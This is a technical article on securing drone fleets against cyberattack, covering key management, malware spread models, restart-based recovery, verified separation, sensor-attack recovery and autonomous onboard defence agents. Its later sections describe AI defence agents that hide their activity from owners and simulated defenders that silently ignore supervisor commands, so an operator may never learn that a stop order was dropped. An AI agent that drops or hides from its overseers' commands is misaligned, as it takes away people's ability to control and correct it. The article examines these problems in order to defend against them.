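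Suppose 50 inspection drones share one signing key. If someone captures one drone and reads the key, they can send valid commands to the other 49 until the operator replaces the key on all of them. A drone that is out of contact keeps accepting the old key. If every drone has its own key, the operator needs to cancel only the captured drone's key, and the attacker cannot use it to command the others. The operator also has to remove the captured drone from the ground station's list of trusted vehicles, or the attacker could use the drone to reach the station.

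A mission signature, as described earlier, is safer if the drone is captured, because the drone stores only a public key. A captor who copies that key can check mission files but cannot sign new ones. But replacing keys does not make the maps, recordings and routes the captor has already copied secret again.

A drone that its owner gets back poses the opposite risk, because the captor may have altered its firmware or attached new hardware. The owner may not know that anyone else had it. ArduPilot's developers warn that someone with physical access could add devices that interfere with the sensors, and that the software's pre-flight checks cannot catch every kind of tampering. Jung and Yoon tested one such device, a spoofer that carries its own inertial sensor. Attestation would not find it, because the drone's software would be unchanged.

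### When an infection grows or shrinks

A simple model shows how much cleaning a fleet needs. Let I(n) be the number of infected vehicles in mission cycle n. Each infected vehicle infects R others in a cycle, and the operator then cleans a share c of all infected vehicles. The next cycle starts with

I(n+1) = (1 + R)(1 − c) I(n)

The infection shrinks only if (1 + R)(1 − c) is below 1, so c must be greater than R / (1 + R). Suppose two drones in a fleet of 100 are infected and R is 0.5. If the operator cleans 20 percent of infected drones per cycle (c = 0.2), the number infected grows by a factor of 1.2 and reaches about 12 after ten cycles. At 40 percent (c = 0.4), the factor is 0.9, and the average number infected falls below one in the same time.

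The formula assumes that cleaning is as likely to reach a new infection as an old one. If new infections stay hidden until the next cycle, the growth factor becomes 1 + R − c, and the operator has to clean a share greater than R for infections to decline.

| Vehicles infected by each infected vehicle per cycle (R) | Share to clean if new infections are visible | Share to clean if they stay hidden for one cycle |
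|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 9% | over 10% |
| 0.5 | over 33% | over 50% |
| 1 | over 50% | not possible |
| 3 | over 75% | not possible |

In the last two rows, even an operator who cleans every visible infection cannot keep up. The only solution is to lower R, for example by stopping drones from exchanging files or by using a fresh memory card for each aircraft.

The model also assumes that R stays constant, which is reasonable only while most of the fleet is clean, because an infected drone eventually runs out of others to infect. It treats every drone as equally likely to infect any other and ignores chance, which matters when there are only one or two infections. Cleaned drones can be reinfected. The value of R depends mostly on how people run the fleet. If a laptop picks up malware from one drone and then connects to 19 others in an evening, R is 19 for that cycle, and the operator would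 have to clean more than 95 percent.

Finally, the model assumes that new infections come only from vehicles. Suppose the operator cleans well enough to give a factor of 0.9, but an infected control station adds two infections per cycle after each clean-up. The number of infections will then level off at 20 instead of falling to zero. The persistent virus at Creech Air Force Base shows why operators should also clean the computers on the ground.

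### Signed updates, quarantine and checks of the whole fleet

Verified boot and signed updates block the simplest foothold, altered firmware without a valid signature, but they depend on the security of the signing process. OpenWrt's *Security Advisory 2024-12-06-1* (2024) describes a flaw in a service that built custom firmware for internet routers. An attacker could have exploited it to make the service produce malicious firmware and sign it with the legitimate key. A router that checked the signature would have accepted the firmware. The same could happen to a drone manufacturer, so the computer that builds the firmware needs as much protection as the key.

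The signature on a software version also stays valid after someone discovers a flaw in the software, so an attacker may be able to install an old version and exploit a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. To prevent this, the drone can store the lowest version number it will accept in a counter that can only increase. However, the operator then can't go back to an older version if a new one causes problems in flight.

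Quarantine deals with any compromise a vehicle may have picked up in the field. Before the vehicle flies again, the operator reads its data on a computer with no connection to the rest of the fleet, inspects the hardware, replaces or erases the memory card, reinstalls the firmware from a trusted copy and attests the result. The procedure lowers R, but it keeps vehicles on the ground longer, and people may skip steps when they are busy. The quarantine computer can also become infected and pass malware from one vehicle to the next, so it has to restart from a clean copy between vehicles.

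After an incident, checking only a sample of drones is risky. If five drones in a fleet of 100 are infected and the operator attests 20 at random, there is a 32 percent chance that the sample includes none of the infected ones. Attesting all 100 removes that uncertainty for the software that attestation measures. It also reveals which drones still run old firmware, but it misses vehicles away on long missions. If the malicious code is in the approved version, attestation does not detect it, so c in the spread model is zero however often the operator checks.

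### Restarting from a clean image

Restarting a computer removes malicious code that exists only in its working memory. If the computer loads its software from read-only storage each time, restarting also removes any changes an intruder made to the installed programs. This is easy on the ground, but a drone in flight has to restart without crashing, and it may be unable to detect whether it is under attack.

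Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, designed a cycle that restarts the computer whether or not there is an alarm:

1. A separate timer chip restarts the computer, which loads its software from read-only memory.
2. The network and debugging ports stay off while a simple safety controller keeps the vehicle stable.
3. The computer uses the vehicle's present state to calculate how long it could survive if an attacker took full control.
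4. It sets the timer to restart before that limit. The timer accepts only one setting per cycle, so an intruder cannot postpone the restart.
5. The computer turns its connections back on and starts the normal controller.

If the vehicle is too close to danger, the safety controller keeps control until the vehicle has enough room to withstand an attack. The method works because physical systems have inertia, so even an attacker with complete control needs time to crash one.

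The limit has to cover the restart as well as the flight time before it. *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) writes this as

T_UC = T_MC + T_RB

where T_MC is the time in normal operation, T_RB is the time needed to restore the clean software, and T_UC is the total time the vehicle may be under unknown control. T_UC has to end before damage becomes unavoidable.

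For a small drone, this limit is a fraction of a second. If an attacker can make a level drone roll with an angular acceleration of 20 radians per second squared, it will reach 45 degrees after √(2 × 0.785 / 20), or 0.28 seconds. In *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (2018), the limit for a simulated quadrotor was 0.37 seconds. The simulated attackers could send any commands to the motors, but the restarts and the safety controller kept the drone within its safe bounds, including a maximum tilt of 45 degrees. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018) extended the approach to a drone following a path in the PX4 simulator.

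Abdi and colleagues tested their design on a physical two-rotor laboratory helicopter that can tilt, rise and turn. The longest safe interval before a restart was 1.23 seconds, and shorter when the helicopter was already descending. The computer took 0.39 seconds to reboot. The helicopter stayed safe and recovered from the attacks, but the calculated availability of its normal controller was only 64.3 percent on average. For a simulated warehouse heating system, the safe interval was as long as 6,235 seconds, and availability was 99.9 percent.

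The bench helicopter's reboot took longer than the simulated quadrotor's limit of 0.37 seconds. A drone like the quadrotor would need a faster way to restore its software, or a second computer to fly it while the first restarted. It would also have very little time between restarts to contact its operator. A slow survey boat in open water should have much more time, because an attacker would need longer to steer it into anything.

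*FIRED* (2017) resets the flight controller of a real quadcopter as often as possible, typically every few seconds or milliseconds, and changes the software at each reset. A plain restart restores a clean copy that contains the same flaw, so an attacker who broke in once can repeat the attack a moment later. If the software has changed, the same attack may fail.

Abdi and colleagues found that frequent restarts at fixed intervals can increase the risk. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in the first hour after a restart, then with hourly restarts, the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 100 hours is 63 percent. Hourly restarts help if the danger would otherwise have grown over time, but not if the first hour is the most dangerous. In one of their examples, most early attacks came soon after start-up and the rest came much later, and restarting made damage more likely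 during the long period in between.

The safety guarantee also holds only if the sensors are accurate, so a restart does not help against GNSS spoofing and could make it harder to detect. As PX4's behaviour at start-up shows, an estimator with no earlier position cannot detect that its first GNSS readings are false. A drone that restarts in flight should therefore save its last trusted position somewhere the intruder cannot change it. It should save its logs too, or the restart will erase evidence of the attack.

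### Keeping a breach in one compartment

Besides restarting, which limits how long an intruder can stay, designers can use separation to limit how far the intruder can get. The most thorough test of separation on aircraft came from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It used formal methods, which produce mathematical proofs that software has certain properties.

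The aircraft team worked on a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can also carry pilots. A red team of professional security testers first attacked the original versions, with six weeks' access to the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. Fisher and colleagues report that the testers took over the quadcopter in flight, shut out the legitimate operator and crashed the operator's computer. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the testers compromised Little Bird's software within an hour, through faults involving third-party components.

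The team then rebuilt much of the software, writing many parts in a language that rules out common memory errors. It also proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. On each vehicle's mission computer, the seL4 kernel isolated the critical code from the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. The table lists the tests over the course of the programme.

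| Stage | Attackers' access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Documentation and source code | Both vehicles compromised |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | The same, with attacks by radio | No break-in after six weeks |
| Both vehicles with separated software | The same, plus full control of the Linux compartment | No escape from the compartment |
| Final Little Bird | Infected maintenance device on a USB port; tampered camera software | Neither attack succeeded |

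The third test is the most relevant to footholds because the red team did not have to break in. Its code destroyed the quadcopter's camera application mid-flight, but the flight controls kept working. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) adds that the red team attacked Little Bird from its camera compartment while it was flying with two test pilots aboard, and again could not get out.

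In the last test, the USB device tried to spread a virus from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer, and the camera software tried to change the helicopter's route. Cofer and colleagues present these as examples of an infected maintenance tool and a compromised supplier, two of the ways an intruder can gain a foothold.

A public demonstration at DEF CON made the same comparison. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that attackers entered an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, replaced the encryption keys for its command link and flew it away, but could not do this to the HACMS version. Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, dates the event to 6 August 2021 and says that DARPA invited the conference's hackers to attack the drone.

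These results are stronger than a test in which attackers happened to fail, because seL4's proof shows why they could not leave the compartment. The proof covers the kernel but not everything around it. The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked. Little Bird's flight-control computer kept a commercial operating system that had no such proof and relied on the mission computer to protect it. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. These limits qualify DARPA's statement that nobody has hacked the system since.

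Separation also leaves the intruder inside the compromised compartment. An intruder in the camera compartment can still steal pictures or send false ones. If the drone uses that camera to recognise landmarks, the intruder can send a false position through a channel that the design permits. The HACMS vehicles had a protected geofence, which overrides other software to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area, but a geofence depends on an accurate position. Because the vehicles treated every authenticated command as legitimate, someone who had copied an operator's key could still have given them orders.

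The amount of work required has limited the use of these methods. The proof for seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code is about 480,000 lines long. Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel's developers estimated two person-years for design and programming and another 11 for the proof. Manufacturers can reuse the kernel without repeating that work, but they still have to decide which parts of their software may communicate. In a later project, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing software inside an seL4 compartment without changing its source code. This reduces the work needed to separate software, but any flaws inside the compartment remain.

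### Unfixed flaws and the duty to update

Fixing flaws lowers the rate of spread as well as the chance of a first infection. If only a share u of the fleet still has the flaw, an infected drone that would have infected R others will infect about uR. The condition for an infection to shrink becomes

(1 + uR)(1 − c) < 1

With R at 1 and a cleaning rate of 20 percent, the infection shrinks if more than three quarters of the fleet has the fix. This assumes that the drones without the fix are spread evenly through the fleet. If they all belong to one team and share a laptop, the infection can keep growing within that team.

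Owners can install a fix only if someone provides it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of most products with digital components to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. This support must last at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Each update must remain available for at least ten years. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default and easy to turn off. A company that builds a drone around an open-source autopilot must also deal with flaws in the autopilot.

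These duties apply from 11 December 2027, and products sold before then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. A separate reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and also covers older products. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

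The Act excludes drones certified under EU aviation safety law, which are mainly those for the riskiest operations. Most consumer drones have a CE mark instead of an aviation certificate, so the Act covers them. The Act also excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security. The security requirements for military drones, which are among the most likely to be captured by an enemy, therefore depend on each purchase contract. Nor does the Act cover road vehicles and ships' equipment that come under certain other EU safety laws.

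Automatic updates close flaws sooner, but they can also deliver a malicious update to a whole fleet in one night, as the attack on cPGuard's customers shows. An operator can limit the damage by updating a few drones first and checking them for a week before updating the rest. During that week, most of the fleet still has the old flaw, and malicious code set to activate after the trial will go undetected.

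## Responding to an attack without a human operator

After an alarm, an unmanned system has to keep the vehicle under control, which on a small drone may mean acting within a tenth of a second. It also has to clean or isolate its computers, which can sometimes wait until the vehicle lands. These tasks require different methods, because reinstalling software does not stop GNSS spoofing and replacing sensor readings does not remove planted code.

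Researchers mostly work on either recovering a vehicle's normal behaviour or defending its software, but not both. The recovery methods assume that the onboard software is sound, and the best-known design for an onboard defence agent leaves abnormal vehicle behaviour to other systems. A vehicle that may face attacks on both its behaviour and its software therefore needs both kinds of response.

### Flying without a trusted sensor

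Recovery from a sensor attack usually follows these steps:

1. A detector raises an alarm, and a diagnosis step works out which sensors are wrong.
2. The vehicle stops using those sensors for control.
3. A model of the vehicle's motion calculates the missing quantities. It starts from the last state recorded before the attack and adds the effect of every command since then.
4. The controller uses these estimates, together with the sensors that still work, until the attack ends or the estimates become too uncertain.
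5. The vehicle lands, returns or continues its mission.

The fourth step needs a time limit because the estimates get worse. If the drone starts with a velocity error v and its estimated acceleration is wrong by a constant a, its position error after T seconds is

E = vT + ½aT²

With v at 0.2 metres a second and a at 0.05 metres per second squared, the error reaches two metres after about six seconds and ten metres after about 16. A two-metre error matters when landing on a small pad, and a ten-metre error matters when staying clear of a power line. If a downward-facing camera still measures velocity to within 0.1 metres a second, the error takes 100 seconds to reach ten metres. A drone that shuts off only the bad sensor can therefore fly safely for much longer than one that shuts off every sensor.

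### Software sensors and PID-Piper

Choi and several other designers of the control-invariant detector published a recovery method in 2020. It runs "software sensors", which use a model of the vehicle to calculate what each real sensor should read. When a real sensor's reading differs too much from the calculated one, the vehicle uses the calculated reading instead.

PID-Piper replaces the controller's output rather than the sensor's. Most autopilots use PID control, which sets each correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. This works well for a gust or a brief fault, but under an attack the false error persists, so the controller keeps correcting for it and pushes the vehicle further off course. *Detection is not enough*, by Dash, Chen and colleagues, describes PID-Piper's second controller, a neural network trained on 30 missions that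 calculates commands from the planned route and from past and present readings. PID-Piper compares the two controllers' outputs and gives control to the network when they differ too much.

Tests of PID-Piper used three real and three simulated vehicles, with attacks on one sensor at a time. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle finished within ten metres of its destination. PID-Piper succeeded in 83 percent of missions and software sensors in 13 percent. The other 17 percent of PID-Piper's missions ended too far from the destination, but no vehicle crashed or stalled. With software sensors, 37 percent of missions ended in a crash or a stall.

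These percentages depend heavily on the attack. In later tests by the same laboratory, at the University of British Columbia, software sensors succeeded in 64 percent of missions when one type of sensor was under attack, and PID-Piper succeeded in all of them. Much of the improvement is probably because the later attacks worked only within 200 metres of the attacker, while the earlier ones were persistent. The laboratory ran its rivals' methods itself, so a test by an independent group would be useful.

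### Diagnosing which sensor to ignore

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) reports the later tests. Its system, DeLorean, adds a diagnosis step to an older recovery method that shut off every sensor after an alarm and steered the vehicle using only a model.

Even when the vehicle survived, shutting off every sensor made its flight less accurate. In one test, the researchers attacked a real drone's GPS and accelerometers as it climbed to ten metres. With every sensor off, the older method had no height reading to show when the drone had reached ten metres, and the drone rose to 18 metres. During a second attack, it took about 20 seconds longer than planned to land and touched down 15 metres from its target. In a similar test, DeLorean kept using the unaffected sensors. The drone strayed at most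 1.5 metres during the first attack and landed at its destination.

DeLorean's diagnosis looks at how much each quantity, such as height or roll angle, changes between readings. Its threshold for each quantity is

δ = median change + 3 × standard deviation

calculated from 15 to 25 missions without attacks. If the change exceeds δ twice in a row, DeLorean treats the sensor behind that quantity as compromised. In simulation, it identified the right sensors in 95 percent of cases. Three simpler methods, which compared each reading with a model's prediction, managed between 56 and 63 percent.

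The table shows the share of simulated missions that succeeded, with crashes in brackets. An attack on one type of sensor affected every sensor of that type on the vehicle.

| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | All sensors shut off | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% (20%) | 100% (0%) | 90% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 2 | 20% (56%) | 20% (64%) | 84% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 3 | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 84% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
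| 4 | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 82% (4%) | 88% (4%) |
| 5 | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 82% (4%) | 82% (4%) |

Software sensors and PID-Piper fail when an attack hits several sensors at once because their models still depend on readings from the other sensors. On three real drones and a real rover, DeLorean succeeded in 92 to 94 percent of missions without a crash. The failed missions ended an average of 15.6 metres from the target.

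The last row of the table is surprising because a drone needs constant feedback to stay upright, and with all five sensor types under attack it has no trustworthy gyroscope. If the model's estimate of angular acceleration were wrong by only 0.2 radians per second squared, the drone would tip to 45 degrees in under three seconds, yet some of the attacks lasted 20 seconds or more. Dash and colleagues added the false data in software, as did the tests of software sensors and PID-Piper. Repeating the tests with real sound and radio signals would show whether the result holds for physical attacks. The tests also left out obstacles and assumed that every mission started in a safe area.

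### Stealthy attacks on the recovery itself

A slow attack can disrupt recovery as well as navigation. If it starts well before the alarm, the "last trusted state" may already be wrong, in which case the model's estimates from that state will also be wrong.

DeLorean records the vehicle's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. After an alarm, it discards the current window and uses the one before. The windows are this long because the stealthy GPS attacks in the tests went undetected for at most 15 to 18 seconds, but the saved window can still contain false data. If the window is 15.5 seconds long and an attack starts ten seconds into it, a detector that takes 15 seconds to respond raises the alarm in the next window, and the last 5.5 seconds of the saved one are false. Starting from the oldest state in the saved window would avoid this, but the model would then have to cover up to 31 seconds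 instead of 15.5.

This seems to have happened in one of the three adaptive attacks that the researchers ran on a simulated drone. They began gradually increasing the false data at 10 seconds, and the detector raised the alarm at 25 seconds. By then the drone was 3.28 metres off course and DeLorean had stored corrupted data. An intermittent attack also corrupted the stored data and pushed the drone 2.1 metres off course. The detector caught the third attack, which was random, within one window. The drone recovered each time because errors of two or three metres were too small to disrupt its control.

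Three attacks on one simulated drone are a limited test. A spoofer who adds three centimetres a second could go undetected for far longer than 18 seconds, and no window of practical length would contain a clean state. It is also unclear how the diagnosis would identify such a drift, because its thresholds for position changes on one of the real drones were between 3.4 and 5.2 metres, and a slow drift never jumps that far between readings.

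In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a flight controller that needs neither an alarm nor a saved state. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. During training in a simulator, one neural network received the drone's state and information about which sensor was under attack, by how much and for how long. It turned these inputs into a short summary, which the controller used to learn to fly. A second network then learned to produce nearly the same summary from only the last 200 sets of readings, and it replaces the first network in flight.

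In simulated quadcopter missions with attacks on one of five types of sensor at a time, the controller reached its goal in about 88 percent of missions and never crashed. When GPS errors grew slowly, either steadily or in small steps, it succeeded in 80.7 percent of missions and ended up 3.2 metres off course on average. A controller trained against a simulated opponent succeeded in 63.2 percent of missions and crashed in 18.4 percent.

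The ARMOR paper does not compare the system with PID-Piper or DeLorean, and ARMOR has not flown on a real drone. The paper also uses a stricter definition of success, five metres instead of ten. All three systems have been tested against stealthy attacks in some form. The PID-Piper paper reports that its system limits the damage from these attacks. The figures above for software sensors all come from more obvious attacks.

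### Land, return or continue

Dash and colleagues warn that a drone that lands in response to an attack may come down in dangerous surroundings or where the attacker can seize it. The inspection drone might land on a road or on the line itself. Returning home is also risky, because an ordinary return relies on the GNSS position, which the attacker may be falsifying.

The best response depends on which measurements are still reliable. A drone that has lost only its position can still hold its height and heading, so it can fly away from the transmitter. If the false signals reach 200 metres and the drone starts at the centre, it needs 20 seconds to get clear at ten metres a second. Under the errors assumed earlier, its position estimate would then be off by 14 metres. At five metres a second, it needs 40 seconds and the error grows to 48 metres. A drone without a reliable attitude estimate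 cannot travel that far and has to land at once or open a parachute. In a swarm, the other drones can recover their positions from fixed radio beacons or landmarks.

Once clear of the attack, the drone must determine when GNSS is reliable again. The true position will differ from the drone's own drifted estimate, so a simple residual test could flag good data as another attack. A mapped landmark or a second navigation source can show whether the GNSS position is correct. Recovery also takes extra energy. DeLorean's recovery used 14 to 22 percent more battery on the real vehicles, mainly because the motors worked harder and the missions took longer. A drone due to land with 10 percent of its charge left may not have enough to recover and still get home.

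### An onboard defence agent

The most detailed design for defending a vehicle's computers is a NATO research group's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019). The design assumes that enemy malware will get into military networks and that the software agent usually cannot prevent this. The agent's job is to find the malware and destroy or weaken it. It must be able to work without help because the vehicle may be keeping radio silence or its link may be jammed.

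AICA has five main functions:

- **Sensing** collects data such as network traffic and file changes, then compares them with known patterns to decide whether something is wrong.
- **Planning** lists possible responses and predicts their effects, and an action selector chooses among them by cost, speed and risk.
- **Action** carries out the plan, checks that each step worked and adjusts the plan if it did not.
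- **Collaboration** exchanges information with other agents or a human operator when a link is available.
- **Learning** uses the results to improve later decisions.

Kott and colleagues illustrate the design with an infected maintenance computer. When technicians connect it to a military vehicle, malware enters the computer that controls the vehicle and starts searching the internal network. The agent on that computer detects the search and alerts the agents on other computers. The malware then changes a configuration file in the battle management system, and the agent there finds that no maintenance was scheduled. The agent on the communications computer, already warned, rejects further changes. The agents isolate their systems, start automated recovery and alert the maintenance team. The vehicle in this example is parked. Isolating the control computer of an aircraft in flight could cause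 a crash, so the agent would need a safe controller to take over, like the one that flies the aircraft during a scheduled restart.

The design permits destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where the agent runs and only under rules set in advance. Even so, Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may disable an important program or destroy data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. That argument is much weaker for a civilian drone that can land and wait for a technician.

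The agent also has to hide from malware that might try to destroy it. Hiding makes it harder for the owner to check what the agent is doing, although the design requires it to report to a human controller on request. An agent that learns during a mission has the same poisoning and attestation problems as a detector that learns during a mission. AICA is a plan for such agents rather than a tested product, and Kott and colleagues leave several difficult parts for later research, including how agents negotiate with one another and how an agent monitors its own security.

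### A drone network that starts out infected

CAGE Challenge 3, a public competition, tested a premise close to AICA's. Its simulated network has 18 drones that relay messages for people in a disaster area. Every drone has malware in its firmware that the defenders cannot permanently remove. At each step, the malware has a 5 percent chance of activating on a random drone. It then takes control of that drone and may infect neighbours, flood the network, block traffic or intercept messages.

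Each drone still under friendly control runs a defending program that chooses one action per step. It can remove an intruder that has only limited access, try to retake another drone, block or unblock a drone's traffic, or wait. Retaking a drone works three times out of four and uses bandwidth along the route. Each drone sees only its surroundings but can broadcast a 16-bit message to its neighbours.

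A game lasts up to 500 steps, and each of the 18 drones tries to send one message per step. Every message that fails or is intercepted subtracts one point, so the worst score is −9,000. A perfect score is practically impossible because some drones are out of range of the rest.

*Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) compared learned defenders with hand-written rules over 1,000 games each. The last column of the table shows the average loss divided by 9,000.

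| Defence | Average score | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8,292.1 | 92% |
| Learned, no messages between defenders | −7,617.8 | 85% |
| Simple rule: always remove local intruders | −7,396.8 | 82% |
| Learned, with messages | −6,745.3 | 75% |
| Hand-written Canary rules | −1,577.7 | 18% |
| Seven Canary drones and 11 learned | −1,487.9 | 17% |
| No malware active | −355.3 | 4% |

Under the Canary rules, each healthy drone broadcasts its identity at every step. If a drone falls silent, its neighbours assume malware has taken it over, pass on a warning and try to retake it. They usually block its traffic before the attempt and unblock it afterwards. When no neighbour needs help, each drone checks itself for intruders.

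The learned defenders had to discover this kind of cooperation by trial and error while 17 others were also changing their behaviour. They did much better when Hicks and colleagues trained them among Canary drones, starting with one learner and adding more until there were 14. Giving the defenders better information about their neighbours also helped. Removing unreachable messages from the training score led to slightly worse results than the original score in a direct comparison (−6,884.4 against −6,770.5).

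The mixed team's 90-point lead over the pure Canary team is small but probably real. It is nearly three times its standard error, although the researchers picked the best mixture after trying many. More importantly, a good communication rule scored about 5,000 points higher than learning from scratch in 2023.

The simulated malware did not try to exploit that rule. A compromised drone that kept broadcasting its identity would look healthy, and one that sent false warnings could make other drones block a healthy neighbour. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to use the protocol against the drones that rely on it. Authentication would stop an outsider from forging these messages, but a compromised drone may hold valid keys.

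### What a CAGE 4 score measures

CAGE Challenge 4 replaced the drones with a simulated office-style network, where a team of defending programs faces a scripted attacker. Researchers use its scores to compare new defenders with two published ones, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They closely reproduced both published results, getting −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert, but found that the scores measure less than they seem to.

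The simulator deducts a point each time a defender uses Restore, an action that reinstalls a computer from a clean copy. The reward tables in the challenge's documentation omit this penalty, which accounts for 41.4 percent of KEEP's loss. When Rice and colleagues ran KEEP and H-MARL on the same 100 games, H-MARL led by 50.89 points, and 40.3 of those came from the penalty. H-MARL's lead is therefore mostly due to fewer Restore commands, and is weaker evidence of how well it protects the network.

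Chance has a large effect too. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and those choices account for 88.9 percent of the variation between games. The same defender's average score over the same 100 games differed by up to 14.9 points between runs, while the top two entries on the public leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. Retraining adds even more variation. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its published method and got average scores of −317, −219 and −190.

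The audit also found that the simulator silently discards any new command that reaches a defender while it is busy, which matters for human control. A Restore keeps a defender busy for five steps, and the simulator applies the penalty for a Restore even when it discards the command. Rice and colleagues wrote a supervisor program that could see every infected computer and order repairs. Against an attacker designed to do more damage, only 60.5 percent of its orders to KEEP and 35.8 percent of those to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited until the defender was free, KEEP's score improved by 172.7 points and H-MARL's by 316.3.

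The supervisor was a script, so the experiment did not measure how well people would do. But with the same fault in a real vehicle, an operator could order a stop and never learn that the vehicle had ignored it. An onboard agent should therefore confirm each order, report when it will act, and let an emergency stop interrupt whatever it is doing.

### Attackers that the defender has not met

Learned defenders can fail against behaviour missing from their training. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) tested six learned defenders in CAGE Challenge 2 against a new attacker that wasted time attacking computers it already controlled. A simple rule-based defender lost fewer points to this attacker, as expected, but five of the six learned defenders lost between 11 and 65 percent more. They still lost far fewer points than the rule-based defender, about 25 to 42 compared with 175.

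Changes to the network did more harm. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and software of two servers, their best defender's total loss roughly tripled. Adding new routes for the attacker, a more realistic change, raised the loss by about a quarter. A drone fleet changes in similar ways whenever the owner adds a vehicle or replaces a companion computer.

Results in the 2026 audit were more mixed. The attacker designed to do more damage raised both defenders' losses about sixfold, but it moves faster and spends more time on actions that lose the defender points, so even a well-prepared defender would lose more to it. Against eight other unfamiliar attackers, KEEP did better than usual against seven and slightly worse against one. An unfamiliar attacker is therefore not always more dangerous, and a fair test has to separate how much harm the attacker can do from how badly the defender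 adapts.

ARMOR shows the same gap in vehicle control. A version trained only on GPS attacks completed 60 percent of missions when the researchers attacked the gyroscope instead, and 50 percent when they attacked the gyroscope and accelerometer together. A version trained only on gyroscope attacks completed 70 percent under GPS attacks. The comparison controller, trained against a simulated opponent, completed at most 5 percent in these tests. ARMOR's training carries over to some new attacks, but the system still needs a safe fallback because it failed in up to half of missions.

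Rice and colleagues know of no deployed defender that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. The defenders in these studies are small networks trained in one simulator, so the results provide little evidence about agents built on large general-purpose models. Those agents would need the same tests, including tests against attackers who have studied how they respond.

### When the response becomes the weapon

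An automatic response gives an attacker a new way to cause harm, because a false alarm may be enough to trigger it. In PID-Piper's tests without attacks, software sensors started an unnecessary recovery in 20 percent of missions, and half of the missions with an unnecessary recovery failed. PID-Piper started one in 10 percent of missions, and none of them failed. The paper reports a false positive rate of zero for PID-Piper because it counts only false alarms that make a mission fail. An attacker who wants to delay a delivery could also use the false alarms that this rate leaves out.

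DeLorean reduces this risk by using its diagnosis to override the detector. In 20 simulated missions with a light wind, it started recovery unnecessarily in one, compared with three or four for the simpler diagnosis methods. That difference is weak evidence, but a second check helps if the two checks fail for different reasons. ARMOR avoids the problem because it has no separate recovery mode that a false alarm could trigger.

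The danger grows if one vehicle's alarm affects a whole fleet. Suppose 50 drones each fly eight hours a day and raise one false alarm per 100 flight hours, for a total of four false alarms a day. If any alarm grounds every drone, the fleet is unusable even when nobody attacks it. If false alarms are independent, requiring alarms from two drones within ten minutes reduces accidental groundings to about one every three days, and requiring them from three reduces that to about one every 80 days.

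A deliberate attacker can defeat this kind of vote because one strong transmitter can set off alarms on several drones at once. The owner could instead ground only the drones near the disturbance and let the others avoid the area. For a suspected software compromise, the owner should group drones by firmware version or shared maintenance laptop, because location matters little. Grounding one group would still disrupt operations, but a false alarm could no longer ground the whole fleet.

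How strong the evidence must be depends on what the response costs. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, B the harm that the response prevents if there is one, and C the cost of responding if there is not. Responding is worthwhile on average if

pB > (1 − p)C

which means that p must be greater than C / (B + C). The table uses invented costs and, for simplicity, sets B at 100 for every response.

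| Response | Cost if there is no attack | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore GNSS for ten seconds | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Return home | 5 | 5% |
| Land immediately | 50 | 33% |
| Erase and reinstall the flight software | 400 | 80% |

In the earlier example of a fleet with rare attacks, about 1 percent of alarms were real, so a single alarm would justify ignoring GNSS for a few seconds but none of the other responses. If camera images also conflicted with the reported position, an attack would be more likely, which might justify a return home.

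The formula can fail against an attacker who wants the response. If someone spoofs a drone to make it land beside them, p is close to one because the attack is real, but B is negative because landing does what the attacker wants. Dash's earlier stealthy attacks sometimes set off automatic landings. A designer therefore has to consider both how likely an attack is and whether anyone would gain by provoking each response. Varying the response can help. For example, the drone could choose among several approved landing sites in a way the attacker cannot predict.

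### Acting alone or waiting for approval

The main reasons to let an unmanned system respond on its own are the need for speed and the loss of communication, which are also why detection often has to happen on board. Kott and colleagues add that few soldiers in the field, even those sitting in the vehicle, have the skills to fight malware.

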